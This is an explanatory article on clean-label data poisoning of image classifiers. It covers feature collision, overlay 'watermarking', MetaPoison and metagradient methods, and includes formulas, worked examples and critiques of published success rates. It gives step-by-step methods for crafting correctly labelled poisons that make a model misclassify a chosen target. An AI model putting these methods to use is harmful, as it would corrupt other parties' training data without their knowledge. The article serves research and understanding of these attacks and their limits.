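# Clean-label data poisoning: how small, crafted changes to training data induce chosen behaviour in neural networks

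## What is a clean-label poisoning attack?

Data poisoning means altering the examples a machine-learning model learns from in order to change how the trained model behaves. An attack is clean-label if every altered example still has the label a human would give it, so someone checking the training set would find no wrong labels. Researchers have studied these attacks mostly on image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

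*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants it to pass one particular bag as safe, but can only make slight changes to a small part of the training images. A human looks through the whole training set, sees ordinary luggage and labels every image correctly. The operators then train the system, check its accuracy on separate images and put it into service. The system seems to work normally, but when the attacker's bag arrives, it classifies the bag as safe.

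Getting images into someone else's training set can be easy. Many dataset builders collect pictures from the web automatically, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker could leave altered images online and wait for a scraper to find them. The collections are also too large to vet closely. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) mention Open Images, with about 9 million samples, and a set of Amazon product data with 233 million in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*

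### How a classifier learns from its data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given an image, it returns a probability for each class. A loss function turns these probabilities into a single number, which is small when the correct label has a high probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small.

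The search proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list with one slope for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Each training step moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ denotes the parameters after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\alpha$ a small step size. In practice, each step uses only a small random set of training images, called a mini-batch. An image affects the network only through the gradients it contributes, so changing its pixels changes those gradients and, slightly, the final parameters.

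The network processes an image in layers. The early layers respond to simple patterns, and the activations of the second-to-last (penultimate) layer encode something closer to the content of the picture. The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of these activations, called the feature space. InceptionV3, one of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, has 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer, so each image becomes a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can lie close together in this space.

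In transfer learning, a developer takes a network already trained on a large dataset and either retrains only its last layer on new data or fine-tunes the whole network gently. This is common where data are scarce. Training from scratch starts from random weights and adjusts every layer. If the early layers are frozen and the network is public, an attacker can compute exactly where any image will lie in the victim's feature space. That feature space does not exist yet when the victim trains from scratch, and the altered images will help shape it.

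### What the attacker may do

The victim is the party that trains on the altered data, or the resulting model. The target is the test image whose classification the attacker wants to change. It is not in the training set, and nobody alters it. The attacker starts from base images, which are ordinary pictures of the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, and turns them into poisons by adding small perturbations. In the luggage case, the bases would be images of harmless bags labelled "safe". In one demonstration by Geiping and colleagues, the target was a photograph of an otter, and the poisons were pictures of Labrador retrievers. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model assigned the target to the class the attacker had chosen, not to some other wrong class.

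The attacker works under two limits. The first is the budget, the share of the training set that they may alter, which is usually less than 1%. For CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, a 1% budget is 500 images. Schwarzschild and colleagues distrust this measure because they found that an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, even when the poisoned percentage stays the same.

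The other limit is the perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A digital colour image stores three values for each pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Under a bound of 8, the attacker can change a red value of 200 to anything from 192 to 208. A change of 8 is about 3% of the scale, which is hard to see. But the bound applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change every pixel at once, raising or lowering each value in whichever direction helps the attack.

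Definitions of "clean-label" differ on whether they include such a bound. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, requires only that the attacker does not control the labels. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) includes a bound on the change to every pixel in its formal definition. The stricter definition has some merit, because some early attacks described as clean-label visibly altered the images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced one method that discouraged large changes without capping them, it made an image of a cat unrecognisable. Another method, with a bound of 25.5, left an image of an aeroplane visibly noisy. They used a bound of 8 in their own comparison of attacks, and every method they tested did worse under it.

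Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and black-box if they know almost nothing. Most clean-label work falls in between. Shafahi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network and its parameters but not the training data. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* knows the victim's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers) but not its random initial weights or the order in which the training images arrive. This attacker has to compute the perturbations on their own model, called a surrogate, and hope that they also work on the victim's model.

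### Other ways to cause a wrong answer

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker alters in the training set: the labels, the inputs or both. Adding test inputs to this scheme allows a comparison between clean-label poisoning and three better-known related attacks. A test-time adversarial example is an image that the attacker perturbs after training so that an ordinary trained model misclassifies it. Label flipping leaves the training images unchanged but gives some of them wrong labels. A trigger backdoor plants a pattern, such as a small patch, in the training data, and the attacker later adds the same pattern to any input they want the model to misclassify.

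| Attack | Alters training inputs | Alters training labels | Alters test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example at test time | no | no | yes |
| Label flipping | no | yes | no |
| Trigger backdoor | yes | in some versions | yes |
| Clean-label targeted poisoning | yes, within the bound | no | no |

The last column determines where each attack is useful. Shafahi and colleagues describe a face-recognition system at a staffed security desk, where nobody can tamper with the picture the camera takes, and a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails, which the retailer cannot edit. Adversarial examples and triggers both fail in these settings. Poisoning could still work, and in the second case the retailer could contribute training data just by sending emails to people inside the organisation. However, the attacker has to pick the target before training begins, whereas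 a trigger works on images the attacker has never seen.

### Why the label restriction makes the problem hard

An attacker who could also write labels could simply add the image of their bag to the training set with the label "safe". Large networks can fit almost any training data, even with arbitrary labels, so training would reduce the loss on that image until the network classified the bag as safe with high confidence. However, a competent inspector could spot the bag at a glance and correct the label.

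In a clean-label attack, the target image never enters the training set and every training image is correctly labelled, so each step of the victim's training rewards correct answers. The attacker must make the trained network misclassify the target by altering only a few hundred training images, each by a few units per pixel.

Geiping and colleagues write the task down, for a single target, as

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

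The part on the right is ordinary training, in which the victim has $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and looks for parameters $\theta$ that give the network $F$ a low average loss on them. The attacker adds the perturbation $\Delta_i$ to image $i$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted perturbations, which change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$ and are zero for every image outside the budget. The part on the left is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained network gives the target $x^t$ the attacker's label $y^{\text{adv}}$. The formula reflects the restriction, since the labels $y_i$ are all correct and $x^t$ does not appear on the right.

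Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one minimisation sits inside another. The perturbations affect the attacker's loss only through $\theta(\Delta)$, the parameters at which training ends. To test a candidate set of perturbations, the attacker apparently has to train a network on the perturbed data and check how it classifies the target, then train again after each change. Trial and error is hopeless at this scale, because 500 CIFAR-10 images, each 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, contain about 1.5 million adjustable values.

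A gradient would give the best direction in which to change all those pixel values at once, but computing it exactly requires differentiating through the entire training run. Changing a pixel alters one parameter update, which changes the starting point for the next update, and so on to the end. The victim's training also starts from random weights and shuffles the images, so the same poisoned dataset can produce many different networks, and the attacker wants as many of them as possible to misclassify the target.

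### Poisoning research before 2018

Research began with simpler models, for which the inner problem is manageable. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Its optimal solution shifts smoothly when one training point moves slightly, and they could calculate the shift with a formula. They copied a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label and then adjusted its pixels step by step to do the most damage. In the runs they present, adding one such point to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They described the need to control labels as an important practical limitation of the method, since labels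 often come from people the attacker does not control.

The same calculation fails for neural networks because it requires a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, and it assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, while developers usually stop well before that. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) avoids the matrix by running a shortened training of the model and then retracing its steps backwards, collecting the gradient with respect to the poison's pixels. On a small network for handwritten digits, with more than 450,000 parameters, 10 poisons among 1,000 training images barely raised the error. Poisons against a simple linear classifier in the same setting raised its error from 2% to 4.3%.

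Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least in this simple case, and called their experiments preliminary. The test was narrow, with three kinds of digit and a poison share below 1%. It also measured the overall error rate, which would hardly have revealed an attack that changes the answer on one image and leaves overall accuracy intact. Their poisons, like those of Biggio and colleagues, started as training examples with deliberately wrong labels. The first clean-label attacks on neural networks were one in 2017 that used influence functions (estimates of how a single training example affects a model) and then Poison Frogs in 2018. Both made progress by setting aside most of the bilevel problem and working on the features that feed the last layer.

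## How can one correctly labelled image change how another is classified?

*Poison Frogs* avoids most of the bilevel problem by assuming that the feature space stays fixed, which holds if the victim retrains only the last layer of a public network. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of poisoning research, considers this scenario realistic because most transfer learning starts from standard public models.

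In that setting, a single poisoned image can be enough, using a method called feature collision. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish and the attacker wants the model to classify it as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog as the base and changes its pixels slightly, until the network's penultimate layer produces almost the same activations for it as for the fish. The altered image still looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog", and the victim trains the last layer to classify it as one. Because the last layer receives almost the same activations for the fish, it classifies the fish as a dog too.

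### How to compute a poison

Shafahi and colleagues define the poison $p$ as the image that minimises a sum of two distances:

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|_2^2$$

Here $t$ is the target, $b$ the base and $f(x)$ the list of penultimate-layer activations for an image $x$. The first term measures the image's distance from the target in feature space. The second measures its distance from the base in pixels, weighted by the constant $\beta$. If $\beta$ were zero, the target itself would be a perfect solution, but any annotator would label it "fish". A very large $\beta$ would produce an image that hardly differed from the base, and its features would stay close to the base's.

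The attacker starts from the base and alternates between two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1}) - f(t)\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

The first step uses gradient descent to change the image's pixels so that its features move closer to the target's, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The second step takes a weighted average of the new image and the base, which moves the image part of the way back to the base. The step size $\lambda$ is small, and the attacker repeats both steps a thousand times or more. Neither step trains a network, so the attacker avoids the repeated training runs that the bilevel problem seemed to require.

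The penalty on pixel distance discourages large changes but does not prevent them. To set a strict limit, the attacker can drop this penalty and clip every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the base image after each gradient step.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a network has a single feature, $f = x_1 + 10x_2$. The feature is ten times as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first. Let the base be $(0, 0)$, where $f = 0$, the target be $(1, 0)$, where $f = 1$, and $\beta$ be 1.

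The feature rises fastest in the direction $(1, 10)$, so the smallest change to the base that produces a given increase in the feature is along that direction. A poison $c \cdot (1, 10)$ has feature $101c$ and squared distance $101c^2$ from the base. The objective becomes $(101c - 1)^2 + 101c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 1/102$, so the poison is $(1, 10)/102$, or about $(0.01, 0.10)$. It lies about 0.1 from the base and almost 1 from the target, but its feature is 0.99, nearly the same as the target's.

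The two alternating steps converge quickly. With a step size of 0.004, the feature is 0.80 after the first round, 0.96 after the second and 0.99 after the third. It settles at 0.995 instead of 0.990 because the averaging step that Shafahi and colleagues print corresponds to half the stated $\beta$. The difference matters little in practice, since the attacker adjusts $\beta$ until the poison looks realistic.

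The victim trains a classifier on this feature. Suppose the nearest training example is at 0 for the base's class and at 1.5 for the target's class, and the classifier puts its threshold halfway between them, at 0.75. The target, at 1.0, falls on the correct side. Adding the poison to the training set, correctly labelled as the base's class, extends that class to 0.99 and moves the threshold to about 1.25, halfway between 0.99 and 1.5. The target, still at 1.0, is now below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly assigns it to the base's class.

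The same argument works with thousands of features. For two classes, the last layer computes a score $w \cdot f(x) + c$, and a positive score means the base's class. The scores of the poison and the target can differ by at most $\|w\| \cdot \|f(p) - f(t)\|$, which is small when their features nearly coincide. If training gives the poison a positive score larger than this bound, the target's score must be positive too. So the attack needs a close collision and a last layer that assigns the poison to the base's class with enough margin.

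### Dogs and fish

Both conditions held in the first experiment of Shafahi and colleagues. They took InceptionV3, pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and froze every layer except the last. They trained the victim to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. After removing test images that also appeared in the training set, they had 698 dogs and 401 fish left, and they made each of these 1,099 images the target of a separate attack. For each attack, they computed one poison with at most 1,000 rounds of the two steps, added it to the training set, and retrained the last layer from random weights.

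All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the poisoned models gave the wrong answer a median probability of 99.6%. Test accuracy was 99.5% before poisoning and fell by only 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang had succeeded on 57% of targets in the same task by altering one image under a stricter pixel limit.

The poisons looked like ordinary photographs. In one example, Shafahi and colleagues used the same dog photograph to make five poisons, each targeting a different fish image, and the results are visually indistinguishable from the original and from each other. The success rate stayed at 100% when they replaced the penalty on pixel changes with a limit of 2 out of 255 on the change to any pixel value.

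To check the mechanism, the researchers compared the class boundary in a model trained on clean data with the boundary in a poisoned model. A single poison image rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. Most of the rotation happened in the first epoch (the first full pass through the training data), so the attack would probably work even if the victim trained for less time or with poorly chosen settings. The rotation reduced accuracy only slightly because, with about 1,800 images in a space of 2,048 dimensions, a boundary can turn a long way without crossing many of them.

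That abundance of dimensions is also the main reason to be cautious about the 100% success rate. The last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training examples to fit. Shafahi and colleagues point out that, as long as the data contain no duplicates, some setting of the weights then fits every example perfectly, and training is certain to find one. The model was therefore bound to give the poison its assigned label. They write that such a success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. Their test with a third class, cats, also had more weights (6,144) than clean training images (2,700), and the attack succeeded on all 100 targets they tried.

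Schwarzschild and colleagues later tried feature collision on a harder transfer-learning task. They trained a ResNet-18 network on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, froze it, and trained a new last layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10. With 25 poisons, a perturbation bound of 8 and full knowledge of the frozen network, the attack succeeded in 22% of trials. The success rate rose to 59% with 100 poisons and 93% with 250. The small images probably make a collision harder. A CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical photograph, and Shafahi and colleagues had found that higher-resolution bases needed fewer rounds. The victim also cropped and flipped the training images at random, which changes a poison's features.

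The attack on a frozen network works, but the number of poisoned images it needs depends on the task. An attack with a single image is most plausible where training sets are small and people contribute their own pictures. The University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a plain-language account of the research, describes a hypothetical company that asks its employees for photographs to set up a face-recognition system. An employee who submits a poisoned photograph gains some control over whom the system recognises.

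### When every layer trains

Feature collision relies on features that the attacker computed before the victim started training. If the victim fine-tunes the whole network, those features can change. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They trained it on clean data first, then added the poison and continued training all the layers for 10 epochs at a low learning rate.

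In one example, the target is an aeroplane and the base is a frog. After 12,000 rounds of the two steps, the poison frog's features coincided with the aeroplane's in the clean model, as intended. But the attack failed. After training on the poison, the poison frog's features had moved back among those of the other frogs, the aeroplane's had stayed among those of the other aeroplanes, and the boundary between the classes had barely moved.

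According to Shafahi and colleagues, the poison exploits flaws in the early layers, which respond too strongly to certain faint patterns. The poison is labelled as a frog, so when training can change the early layers, it can reduce the loss by correcting these flaws, which removes the poison's resemblance to the aeroplane.

The two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose training can now also change the factor of 10 on the second pixel, and the ordinary images barely constrain that factor because they hardly vary in that pixel. If the factor drops to 5, the poison's feature falls from 0.99 to 0.5, which is on the correct side of the original threshold at 0.75. The target's feature stays at 1.0 because its second pixel is 0. The network now classifies both images correctly without any change to the threshold.

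Training on a single poison teaches the network to tell that poison from the target. This is similar to adversarial training, where developers defend against test-time attacks by training the network on perturbed images with correct labels so that it learns to ignore the perturbations. If the network can adjust all its layers, the attacker has to make poisons that stay hard to separate from the target even after the network has adapted.

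### Fifty poisons and a faint copy of the target

Shafahi and colleagues did this by blending the target into the base before computing the perturbation. They call the technique watermarking, although its purpose has nothing to do with marking ownership. Each base becomes a weighted average of two images,

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1 - \gamma)\, b,$$

where $\gamma$ is the opacity of the overlay, usually 0.2 or 0.3. The poison then contains some of the target's actual visual content. In the two-pixel example, an overlay of 30% gives the base a first pixel of 0.3, and no change to the factor on the second pixel can remove that.

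The attack also used many poisons, each made from a different base. To resist them, the network has to find features that separate every poison from the target while keeping the target with its own class. A network of moderate size often fails to do this when the bases are varied enough. Training then moves the poisons towards their labelled class, which is the class of the bases, and the target moves with them.

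The boundary again stays almost still, turning by fractions of a degree, while the target's features move across it. With the frozen InceptionV3, the target's features could not move, so the boundary rotated past them instead. In both cases the victim sees a low training loss and correct labels, but the model misclassifies one image.

Attacks with more poisons succeeded more often. The experiments used between 1 and 70 poisons, with 30 trials on random targets for each number. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, and an overlay of 30%, the network classified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. Attacks that used frogs to change the class of an aeroplane were less successful, and lowering the overlay to 20% reduced their success further. With 30 trials, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so these figures are only rough estimates.

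Some targets seem easier to attack than others. Shafahi and colleagues picked the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence. They reasoned that such an image lies far from the rest of its class, so the network can change its answer there without changing many others. Attacks with 50 poisons succeeded on 70% of these outliers, compared with 53% of random aeroplanes. If the second figure also comes from 30 trials, the gap is only about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence at best. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) extends the idea to test images in general. It measures how easy an image is to classify by the share of training epochs, over several random initialisations, in which the model gets it right, and hypothesises that images with low shares are the easiest to poison.

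To find out which parts of the method matter, Shafahi and colleagues attacked one aeroplane, to which the clean network gave a probability of roughly 70% of being an aeroplane, with 50 poisons and removed one ingredient at a time. The full attack succeeded, and each of the reduced versions failed:

- With all 50 poisons made from the same frog, the network learned to recognise that frog under perturbation, as in adversarial training.
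- With varied frogs and the overlay but no optimisation, the target stayed in its own class.
- With varied frogs and optimisation but no overlay, the attack failed too.

The last result comes from a single target, which is weak evidence, but independent work supports it. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) repeated the fine-tuning experiment in *MetaPoison* and also found that feature collision fails without the overlay. Their own method succeeded without it, using poisons whose features do not coincide with the target's at all. After fine-tuning, the target had again crossed the boundary. Feature collision is therefore not the only way to move a target's features across the boundary.

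### Is a 30% overlay still imperceptible?

A 30% overlay changes each pixel value by 30% of the difference between the target and the base. If a pixel is 200 in the base and 50 in the target, blending lowers it by 45, to 155. To keep the change within a bound of 8, the two images would have to differ by less than 27 at every pixel, which hardly ever happens with a frog and an aeroplane. Most of these poisons would therefore not meet the stricter definition of clean-label, which includes a perturbation bound.

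Shafahi and colleagues argue that people would still label the images correctly. They describe a 30% overlay on CIFAR-10 images as often hard to recognise and a 50% overlay as noticeable. The poison dogs, which contain a faint bird, look better than the poison frogs, which the researchers acknowledge do not always look clean. They also argue that an inspector does not know what the target is and would not see all the poisons side by side. These points are reasonable, but they rest on the researchers' impressions, because they did not test the images on annotators. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that they already look blurred, which makes a ghostly shape easier to miss than in a sharp photograph.

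*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) gives more direct evidence for feature collision without a strong overlay. It applies the method to reward models, which are networks that score generated images by how much people would like them, and keeps every change within a bound of 8. In a blind study, annotators compared perturbed images with inferior ones, with 120 pairs in each condition and three annotators for each pair. They preferred the perturbed image in about 92% of pairs, which was the label the attacker needed. So annotators can supply the intended labels when the perturbations are small, but the study does not show whether they would do so for the poison frogs, whose changes are several times larger.

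The overlay also weakens the claim that the target never enters the training set. Adding fifty images that are each 30% aeroplane and labelled "frog" is partly equivalent to adding the aeroplane itself with the wrong label, which is the trivial attack that the clean-label restriction was meant to exclude. The attack is still not trivial, because the overlay failed in the ablation when used without optimisation. The 60% success rate comes from combining the overlay with the collision.

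Shafahi and colleagues also suggest a more natural way to include the target. Photographs often contain several objects but carry one label, so an attacker could show the aeroplane flying in the background behind a frog, or add Bob to group photographs of Alice. A human would still accept the label. Shafahi and colleagues did not report testing this.

### A small network with a head start

The network in these experiments, a scaled-down AlexNet, was easy to poison. Without any poisoning, it classified all its training images correctly but only 74.5% of the test images. A ResNet-18 that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on the same dataset with standard methods reached about 95% test accuracy.

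Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack with 50 poisons and the 30% overlay. On the same type of AlexNet, it succeeded in 92% of 100 trials, well above the original result, perhaps partly because their victim trained on the poisons for twice as many epochs. They then changed one condition at a time. The success rate fell to 4% with a ResNet-18 as the victim, to 7% with the perturbations held within a bound of 8, and to 7% when they flipped only the target image from left to right before the trained model classified it.

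The last of these results matters for any attack on a physical object, because a camera at a security desk will never take exactly the picture the attacker used to compute the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the flip as a rough test of this, since they could not take new photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10. A mirror image is a fairly mild substitute for a new angle or different light.

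The term "end-to-end training", which Shafahi and colleagues use for these experiments, can also mislead, because although all the layers train, they start from weights already trained on clean CIFAR-10 data for 200 epochs. The victim then continues training on the same images with the poisons added. In effect, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note, the attacker alters the training set only for the last few epochs. The attacker also knows the starting weights, and so can compute the poisons using exactly the features the network has when they are added. When a victim trains from random weights, the attacker has no such fixed features to work from, and feature collision never succeeded when Huang and colleagues tried it in that setting.

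## How can perturbations steer a network that is trained from scratch?

Feature collision fails against a victim that starts from random weights, but an attacker can still use the gradients that the poisons contribute to training. One way is to differentiate through the training steps to find how each pixel affects the attacker's loss some steps later. The other, known as gradient matching, avoids that differentiation by altering the poisons until their gradients point in the direction that would teach the network the wrong label for the target.

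### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison, the method of Huang and colleagues, was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. It replaces the victim's long training run with two steps on a surrogate:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1), \qquad X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta \nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

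$X_p$ is the pixels of the poisons, and $\beta$ is the size of the change the attacker makes to them. The training loss covers both clean images and poisons, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss on the target. Since $\theta_2$ depends on the poisons through both steps, the chain rule gives the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to each poison pixel.

A model with a single parameter shows how such a derivative passes through training. Suppose the model predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$, and starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. Its only training example has the label $y = 1$, and the attacker wants $\theta$ to grow as fast as possible. The first step gives $\theta_1 = 0.1x$ and the second gives $\theta_2 = 0.2x - 0.01x^3$. At $x = 1$, the derivative of $\theta_2$ with respect to $x$ is $0.2 - 0.03 =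 0.17$, so raising $x$ by 0.1 should raise $\theta_2$ by about 0.017. Training again with $x = 1.1$ raises $\theta_2$ from 0.190 to 0.207, as predicted. The attacker can therefore calculate which way to change the input without trying out alternatives.

Two steps are a tiny part of a real training run. The victims of Huang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs of 400 mini-batches, or 80,000 steps, and the attacker does not know the initial weights or the order of the images. Poisons computed on one surrogate at one stage of training worked only for that surrogate at that stage. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates, each at a different epoch, and repeats the following round 60 times:

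1. Copy each surrogate, train the copy for two steps with the poisons included, and compute the attacker's loss on the target.
2. Average the 24 losses, change the poisons' pixels in the direction that lowers the average, and clip the changes to the permitted size.
3. Train each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data, and give new random weights to any that has reached the last epoch.

The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. A slight shift of the image's colours was also allowed, so the total change to a pixel could exceed 8.

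Ablations support most of this design. Poisons made with one surrogate were ineffective, and the success rate levelled off at around 24 surrogates. Looking one step ahead was not enough, but two to nine steps worked about equally well. The evidence for giving surrogates new weights is weaker. Doing so raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Huang and colleagues call this increase significant, but if each figure comes from 100 victims, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

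MetaPoison tested its attack on ten target images for each of two pairs of classes, with six newly initialised victims per target. With a poison budget of 1%, between 40% and 90% of the victims gave the target the attacker's label, depending on the architecture and the classes. ResNet-20 victims classified the target bird as a dog in 72% of cases. The attack was also stronger than feature collision when the victim fine-tuned a trained network, reaching 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images.

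The poisons work through small effects that accumulate during training. Huang and colleagues measured the attacker's loss, which is negative when the network gives the target the attacker's label. In a test with a 10% budget, optimising the poisons lowered the average loss two training steps later from about 9 to about 4, but never below zero. So the poisons in a mini-batch push the parameters slightly in the attacker's favour, though not enough to flip the classification within two steps, and the victim trains on them again in every epoch.

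The size of the poison budget also matters. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet-20 networks at each of three budgets, all with the same target bird. Without poisons, the attacker's loss rose to about 12 by the end of training. With a budget of 0.5%, it stayed around zero, and some of the networks misclassified the bird. With 5%, it fell to about −6, and almost all of them misclassified it. Training and validation accuracy, which developers usually watch, followed the same curves at all three budgets and so gave the victim no sign of the attack.

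Huang and colleagues found that 500 poisons taken from a set of 5,000 computed together worked better than 500 computed as a set of that size, even though both used the same base images. The reason is unclear, but they suggest that having more pixels to adjust makes the optimisation easier. The result also means that the poisons can work when part of the set is missing. It complicates the reported budgets, because the experiments at different budgets used subsets of the same 5,000 poisons. An attacker who could place only 50 images would still have computed thousands.

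MetaPoison's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Geiping and colleagues put it at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They count 60 rounds of three steps for each of 24 surrogates, then double the total to account for differentiating, which makes 8,640 epochs. They add 253 for preparing the surrogates, but the sum they print for this comes to 276, so the total should be 8,916. Huang and colleagues report about six GPU-hours for 500 poisons with a small six-layer network. That is manageable, but the computation grows with the size of the whole training set because the look-ahead steps include clean images. Geiping and colleagues estimate more than 500 GPU-days for ImageNet, which has over a million images.

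### Differentiating through a whole training run

Huang and colleagues doubted that a longer look-ahead would be better. They argued that numerical errors build up with every step, and that an exact gradient would fit the poisons too closely to one set of initial weights and one order of images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues have since computed exact gradients through complete training runs and used them for a different kind of poisoning (*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, 2025).

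They treat training as a sequence of states $s_0, \dots, s_T$. Each state contains the parameters and anything else the training algorithm keeps track of, and each follows from the one before it by an update $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$, where $z$ is the part of the training data that the attacker controls. If $\phi$ is the loss of the finished model, its gradient with respect to the data, which they call the metagradient, is

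$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial z} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, z)}{\partial z}$$

The first factor is how the state after an update affects the final loss through all the later updates. The second is how the data directly affects that update. The first factor is easy to compute at the last step, and each earlier value follows from the one after it, so the calculation runs backwards from $s_T$ to $s_0$.

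The calculation needs the states in reverse order, but storing every state of a large model takes too much memory to be practical. Muñoz-González and colleagues had recovered earlier states by running the updates backwards. Engstrom and colleagues point out that many common training algorithms cannot be inverted, and that inversion introduces rounding errors. Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. It divides the run into $k$ segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then divides the segments again, beginning with the last. For a run with 1,024 states and $k = 32$, it holds at most 64 states at once and repeats the equivalent of two extra training runs. With $k = 2$, it would need only 20 states but ten extra runs. The repeated training must reproduce the original exactly, so the order of the images and every other random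 choice must stay fixed within a run.

Exact gradients were not enough. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite and mostly useless. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but in standard training the final loss can be such a jagged function of the data that the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away.

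They call a training procedure metasmooth if it avoids this problem, and they measure this by training three times, first on the original data, then on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and finally on data shifted twice as far in the same direction. They then check whether each parameter moved the same way from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. The average over all parameters, weighted by how far each moved in total, lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the finished model responds steadily to changes in the data.

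A few changes made the training of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 much smoother, including widening the network, normalising activations before each nonlinear function instead of after it, and dividing the last layer's output by 10. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Following metagradients could raise the model's loss more when training was smoother.

Engstrom and colleagues then let an attacker alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training examples, or 2.5%, to lower overall test accuracy. In every round, they trained a new network from random weights, computed the metagradient and adjusted the poisons. Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, which is lower than the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the clean data. The best earlier method, Gradient Cancelling, first looks for parameters with poor accuracy and then for poisons that would make training settle there. It lowered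 accuracy by less than 1 point in the same test. The drop originally reported for Gradient Cancelling was larger, but Engstrom and colleagues required the poisons to be valid images, with every pixel value within the normal range.

A real attacker cannot ask the victim to train smoothly, so the researchers also tested the finished poisons on a standard version of the network. Accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This answers part of Huang and colleagues' objection. Poisons computed with exact gradients carry over to new initial weights, and even to a somewhat different network, at least when each round uses a new run.

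However, this attack alters the labels as well as the images, so it is not clean-label. The pixels only have to stay within valid values, so the poisons need not resemble the originals. The attack is also untargeted and lowers accuracy overall, which a victim would notice. Metagradients could in principle serve a clean-label attack on a single target, since keeping the labels fixed and limiting the pixel changes would only restrict the adjustment in each round. But the experiment does not show how well that would work.

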